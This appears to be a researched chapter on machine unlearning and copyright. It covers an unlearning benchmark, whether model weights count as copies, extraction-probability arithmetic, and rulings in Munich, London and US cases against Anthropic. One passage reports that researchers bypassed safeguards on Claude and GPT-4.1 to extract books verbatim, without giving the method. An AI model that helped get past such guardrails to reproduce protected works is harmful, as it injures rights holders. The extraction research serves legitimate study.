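For characters, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, built a benchmark from 20 invented characters and logos. They generated pictures of each in different settings and forms, such as action figures and T-shirt prints, and wrote 2,420 pairs of questions and answers. They then taught the material to two models that take in pictures and text and answer in text, and tried to make the models unlearn 5% of it. These are the results for the larger model, which has seven billion weights:

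| Method | Key details forgotten (%) | Forgotten with new pictures and questions (%) | Fluency on retained material (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.1 | 86.4 | 50.5 |
| KL regularization | 72.1 | 73.1 | 51.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 42.5 | 39.2 | 60.9 |
| Training to prefer refusals | 11.3 | 10.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient difference | 7.5 | 10.7 | 53.8 |

No method did well at both forgetting the targeted material and preserving performance on the rest. When Kwon and colleagues raised the share to be forgotten to 20%, the first three methods in the table made the models forget all of it, but fluency on the retained material fell to zero. Gradient ascent and KL regularization were also much less effective when a question showed the character than when it gave the name. The models may have lost the connection between the name and the facts while still recognizing the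 character by sight.

These results are discouraging, but they come from questions such as what a character's main ability is. As with the Harry Potter experiment, much of the information tested is not protected by copyright. The models cannot generate images, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an image generator would stop producing the character.

### Whether compliance has to be perfect

Most of these objections lose some force if a court will accept an imperfect remedy, as the EU's Court of Justice did in a 2019 privacy case. The court held that when Google removed search results under the right to be forgotten, it could limit the removal to its European versions, with measures to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" European users from reaching the links. Google did not have to delete the underlying information.

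That ruling does not bind a US copyright court, and copyright law may be stricter. Scharrenberg and Sun describe three positions a court could take on the similarity that remains after unlearning. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable for every infringing output, although its efforts might affect the remedy. A court could instead ask whether the remaining similarity is substantial enough to matter, or whether the developer made reasonable efforts.

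Bogen and colleagues favour reasonable best efforts. They concede that suppression could be acceptable in copyright cases if judges accept the tests of how well it works, but warn that the penalties for failure are heavy and can be criminal. They also thought unlearning was unlikely to improve much soon. That looks too pessimistic for long quotations, given how well BloomScrub and Anchored Decoding did.

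Alkhatib and colleagues would give judges better evidence in the form of a statistical limit on how often a model produces unwanted output. They prefer a model trained on someone's data with such a guarantee to one that was not trained on the data but might reveal it anyway. This seems right when the complaint is about outputs. But their main example, conformal prediction, sets the limit from a sample of test cases, and its guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the sample. People trying to extract a novel do not write typical prompts. Someone also has to decide which outputs in the sample are infringing copies, and no computable test for that exists yet.

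### When removal or suppression is necessary or sufficient

Bogen and colleagues reduce the choice to four questions: whether removal is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and the same two questions about suppression.

If a chatbot recites a newspaper article and the newspaper objects only to the recitation, the developer does not have to remove the article from the model's weights, because a filter can block the text. Removal becomes necessary if the court finds that the training itself was unlawful and wants it undone. It is not sufficient unless the developer also removes near-copies that came from other sites, and even then a filter would be a sensible precaution. Suppressing the text with a filter is necessary in practice and may be sufficient. Because the article has a fixed text, a judge can set a maximum length for quotations and check whether the filter enforces it. However, the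 filter will block some lawful quotations and miss some close paraphrases.

Removing the owner's pictures of a cartoon character is not sufficient, as CommonCanvas shows, and removing everything that resembles the character would damage the model. Bogen and colleagues class this as a case where suppression is necessary. It is much harder to establish whether suppression is sufficient here than for the article, because the filter has to recognize the character in any pose or costume and still allow parodies. A judge could approve a filter that did well on a large set of test prompts, but could not write a limit into the order comparable to a maximum quotation length.

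## Whether the trained model is itself a copy, and what courts can order

An output filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a novel, but the novel may still be in the weights. If the weights are legally a copy, the developer copies the novel again every time it duplicates the model, even if no user ever sees a line of the book. Filtering would then leave the infringement in place, and a court could treat the model itself as an infringing article. Bogen and colleagues set aside whether the weights are a copy, but two of their legal co-authors, Grimmelmann and Lemley, have given different answers in separate work with the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper.

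### The view that a memorized work is a copy

The US copyright statute defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine". Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work fits this definition. They say the copying happens during training, and regurgitation is only a symptom of it. They take no position on whether the copy infringes.

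When a model continues a novel for hundreds of pages from its first sentence, the rest of the text must come from the weights. Defenders of AI companies often reply that the user's prompt creates the copy. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times's lawsuit by saying that a toothpick, measured from exactly the right point and translated into English, also contains the day's lead article. But in his example, the article would be in the measuring instructions. Similarly, Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types it in.

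### The view that only easily extracted works are copies

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to take a narrower view and find a copy of a work in a model only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley discloses having represented the defendants in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, an artists' suit over image generation, but had no clients as of July 2026.

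Lemley and Cooper do not think the statute's wording can settle whether a trained model is a copy. Read literally, it says that a work is "fixed" only when the author has authorized the copy, so an infringing copy could never exist. Courts have ignored this problem, and the two look to older technologies instead. A compressed photograph loses some detail, but the file produces the same picture every time, so they would call it a copy. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that new map files for a video game infringed because they contained instructions for building levels out of the game's copyrighted images. A model that reliably returns a book from a short prompt seems close to these examples.

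It is harder to say whether a model contains a copy of a passage that it produces only once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper argue that the other 999 outputs are not stored in the model in advance. If a model stored everything it could output, one that runs on a single computer would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They tentatively conclude that such a model contains the ingredients for the passage rather than the passage itself, but they admit that the argument is weaker when the memorized text is far more probable than any single alternative.

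Lemley and Cooper call their answer unsatisfying as policy. A model's legal status would depend on the state of extraction research, so a better extraction technique could turn a lawful model into an infringing one. Developers that release weights publicly could also owe more in damages because every download makes another copy, even though public release doesn't increase memorization. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on whether the model generates infringing output.

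Even if a court found a copy in the weights, the developer might not be liable. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy that nobody can practically extract might be *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to infringe, though this would extend existing doctrine. The copy might also be fair use for the same reasons as training, but that argument may be weaker because the model is a commercial product in a way that the dataset is not.

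No US court has decided whether weights contain copies of memorized works. Courts have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, and Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical" in *Kadrey*. The Copyright Office thinks anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cites no case for this.

### The view that nothing done later can cure unlawful training

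*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning comes too late to cure the infringement, which was complete when the developer downloaded the works and trained on them. Similarly, a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft, though the punishment may be lighter.

They assume the best possible unlearning, in which the changed model's outputs are statistically identical to those of a model retrained from scratch without the work. They argue that liability for the original copying would remain even then, and that the weights remain an infringing copy as long as any technical means could recover the work. The second argument is hard to reconcile with their assumption, because prompting a perfectly unlearned model would recover no more of the work than prompting a model never trained on it.

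Utsunomiya and colleagues' whole argument depends on the premise that unlicensed training infringes copyright. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* held that the training they considered was fair use, which is not infringement, so such a ruling leaves nothing to remedy. They cite *Bartz* in support, but the part of the ruling that went against Anthropic concerned its library of pirated books. *Ross* supports their premise better, although Ross's system was not generative.

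They also count the temporary copies that a computer holds in working memory during training, relying on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision. Lemley and Cooper note that two other appeals courts have since held that buffering a work for a few seconds does not create a copy. Training loads the same works repeatedly, so a court might distinguish those cases.

Where the copying was unlawful, Utsunomiya and colleagues are right that unlearning cannot erase the original wrong. Judge Alsup wrote in *Bartz* that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of having pirated it, though it might affect the damages. But a judge who awards damages for past copying still has to decide what happens to the model, and unlearning could be part of that decision.

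Utsunomiya and colleagues would go further. They recommend returning to a checkpoint from before the disputed works entered training and retraining from there, because otherwise the developer keeps the benefit of the works in its weights and the head start they gave it. They add that even after a fair use ruling, a website's owner may still sue for breach of contract if the site's terms forbid scraping.

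### A worked example

Suppose that a model has been trained on a novel and a user supplies the words just before a 50-token passage. At each step, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting the whole passage is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515, or about 1 in 194

The developer then applies an unlearning method that reduces each probability to 0.8:

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000143, or about 1 in 70,000

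A modest change to each token's probability has made the passage about 360 times rarer if the system picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Someone who runs the model can instead choose *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. A token with a probability of 0.8 must be the most probable, since the alternatives share the remaining 0.2. Greedy decoding would therefore produce the passage every time, both before and after unlearning.

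By Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the model has memorized the passage in both states. The probability of producing the passage only has to be high enough to rule out coincidence, and 1 in 70,000 easily is. Lemley and Cooper report tests on books that models could not have been trained on, such as later sequels. The probability of producing a given passage from those books was at most about 10⁻¹⁶, more than 100 billion times lower than 1 in 70,000.

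The model probably still contains a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test too, because greedy decoding can still extract the passage easily. To prevent this, the unlearning would have to make another token more probable than the correct one at enough points to break up the passage. A company that keeps its weights private and offers only a chatbot has a better defence after unlearning. Few users would try 70,000 times, so the company could argue that the remaining copy is *de minimis*.

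According to Utsunomiya and colleagues, the change does not affect liability for the training. If the training was unlawful, the developer would still be liable even if the probability fell to zero.

### Measured extraction rates for books

Real books vary far more than this example. The first Harry Potter book, which researchers extracted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, is at one extreme. Lemley and Cooper report that throughout the book, the model had a probability of more than 95% of producing the next 50 tokens exactly, or an average of about 0.999 per token. The full text the researchers generated matched the book by 99.2% on simple measures of similarity. They also extracted hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word.

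The same model did not reproduce *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, even though Meta had trained on it. Earlier Llama models of similar size memorized less of the famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models and concluded that the sweeping claims on both sides of the lawsuits oversimplify how much models memorize.

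Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, recovered up to 95.8% of a book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, but only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok. All four models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

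A court that adopted Lemley and Cooper's test would need separate evidence for each model and each work, which could be expensive. Their research group used more than a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated ebooks.

### Conflicting rulings in Munich and London

European courts have already ruled on whether a model contains copies. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about nine song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. It held that both the lyrics memorized in the models and those in the outputs were copies. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages. According to Lemley and Cooper, the decision is under appeal.

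An output filter alone would not comply with the ruling against OpenAI, because the court treated the copy in the model as a separate infringement. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the weights, get a licence or stop using the models where the order applies.

The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the American music generator Suno. The case covered six songs, and ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) mentions "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the hits at issue. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) quotes a law firm's summary of the four infringements that the court found:

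- copying the songs for training in the United States;
- copying them through memorization in the model in Germany;
- making them available to the public by offering the model;
- copying them and making them available through outputs.

The Munich court had to apply American law to judge the training, and it discussed fair use for 30 pages. It found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. On memorization, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly.

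The judgment prohibits Suno from generating close imitations of the six songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute*. Suno must also pay damages, according to Rath (2026) in *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma*. A good filter might satisfy the ban on outputs but would not address the finding about memorization. Suno can appeal, since this was a first-instance ruling.

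The High Court in London had reached the opposite result on 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs, partly because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had imported. The judge rejected this because the model did not store Getty's pictures. The court found only limited trade mark infringement, from Getty watermarks that appeared in some outputs, and did not order Stability to change or destroy the model on copyright grounds. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

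The courts disagree about what counts as storage, and they also had different evidence. GEMA could show that a model produced particular lyrics. The London judge reasoned about a whole model trained on billions of images, each of which has little effect on it. That is true of most images, but researchers extracted the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from an early version of Stable Diffusion. A photographer with similar evidence about their own picture might have a stronger case than Getty did.

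An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, which may soon rule on the question.

### The music publishers' case against Anthropic

*Concord v. Anthropic* is the closest American counterpart to the GEMA cases. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in October 2023 over song lyrics that Claude reproduced. They asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to block such outputs and barring it from training new models on their lyrics.

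The parties settled the request about outputs through an agreement that Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to future models. If the publishers report that the guardrails have failed, Anthropic must investigate, and the court can resolve any dispute. The guardrails are a form of suppression, and the agreement did not require Anthropic to change any weights or admit infringement.

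In March 2025, Judge Lee refused the injunction against training. The lawsuit listed about 500 songs, but the publishers wanted the order to cover everything they owned or controlled, which could be hundreds of thousands of songs and was still growing. Lee doubted that the court could enforce an order with such an unclear scope. The publishers had also failed to show irreparable harm, and the court had not decided whether training was fair use. A removal order would have the same problem of scope, because a developer cannot remove works that nobody has identified.

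The publishers asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 23 March 2026. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the motion covers 499 songs, which the publishers argue Anthropic infringed both in training and in Claude's outputs. Anthropic filed its own motion in April. It argued that training was fair use and that users caused any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Cooper and Grimmelmann's account of memorization directly challenges Anthropic's argument about users.

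Anthropic also said that it had no particular need for these lyrics. In August the publishers replied that this defeats the fair use defence (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic's statement could also matter for a remedy, because if Claude can do without the lyrics, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that training future models without them was an unreasonable burden.

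At a daylong hearing in October, Judge Lee seemed open to the fair use defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360 also reported that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at the hearing on 30 October. News reports since then have not mentioned a decision on the motions.

In a separate suit by the publishers over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

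### What the Bartz settlement covered

In the largest settlement so far, *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also promised to destroy the pirated files, but this promise did not extend to trained weights, so the settlement did not change any model.

The court had already held that the training was fair use, so the remaining claims concerned how Anthropic had acquired and kept the books. The settlement gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It released only claims about past conduct and excluded claims about outputs, so an author could still sue if Claude reproduced a book.
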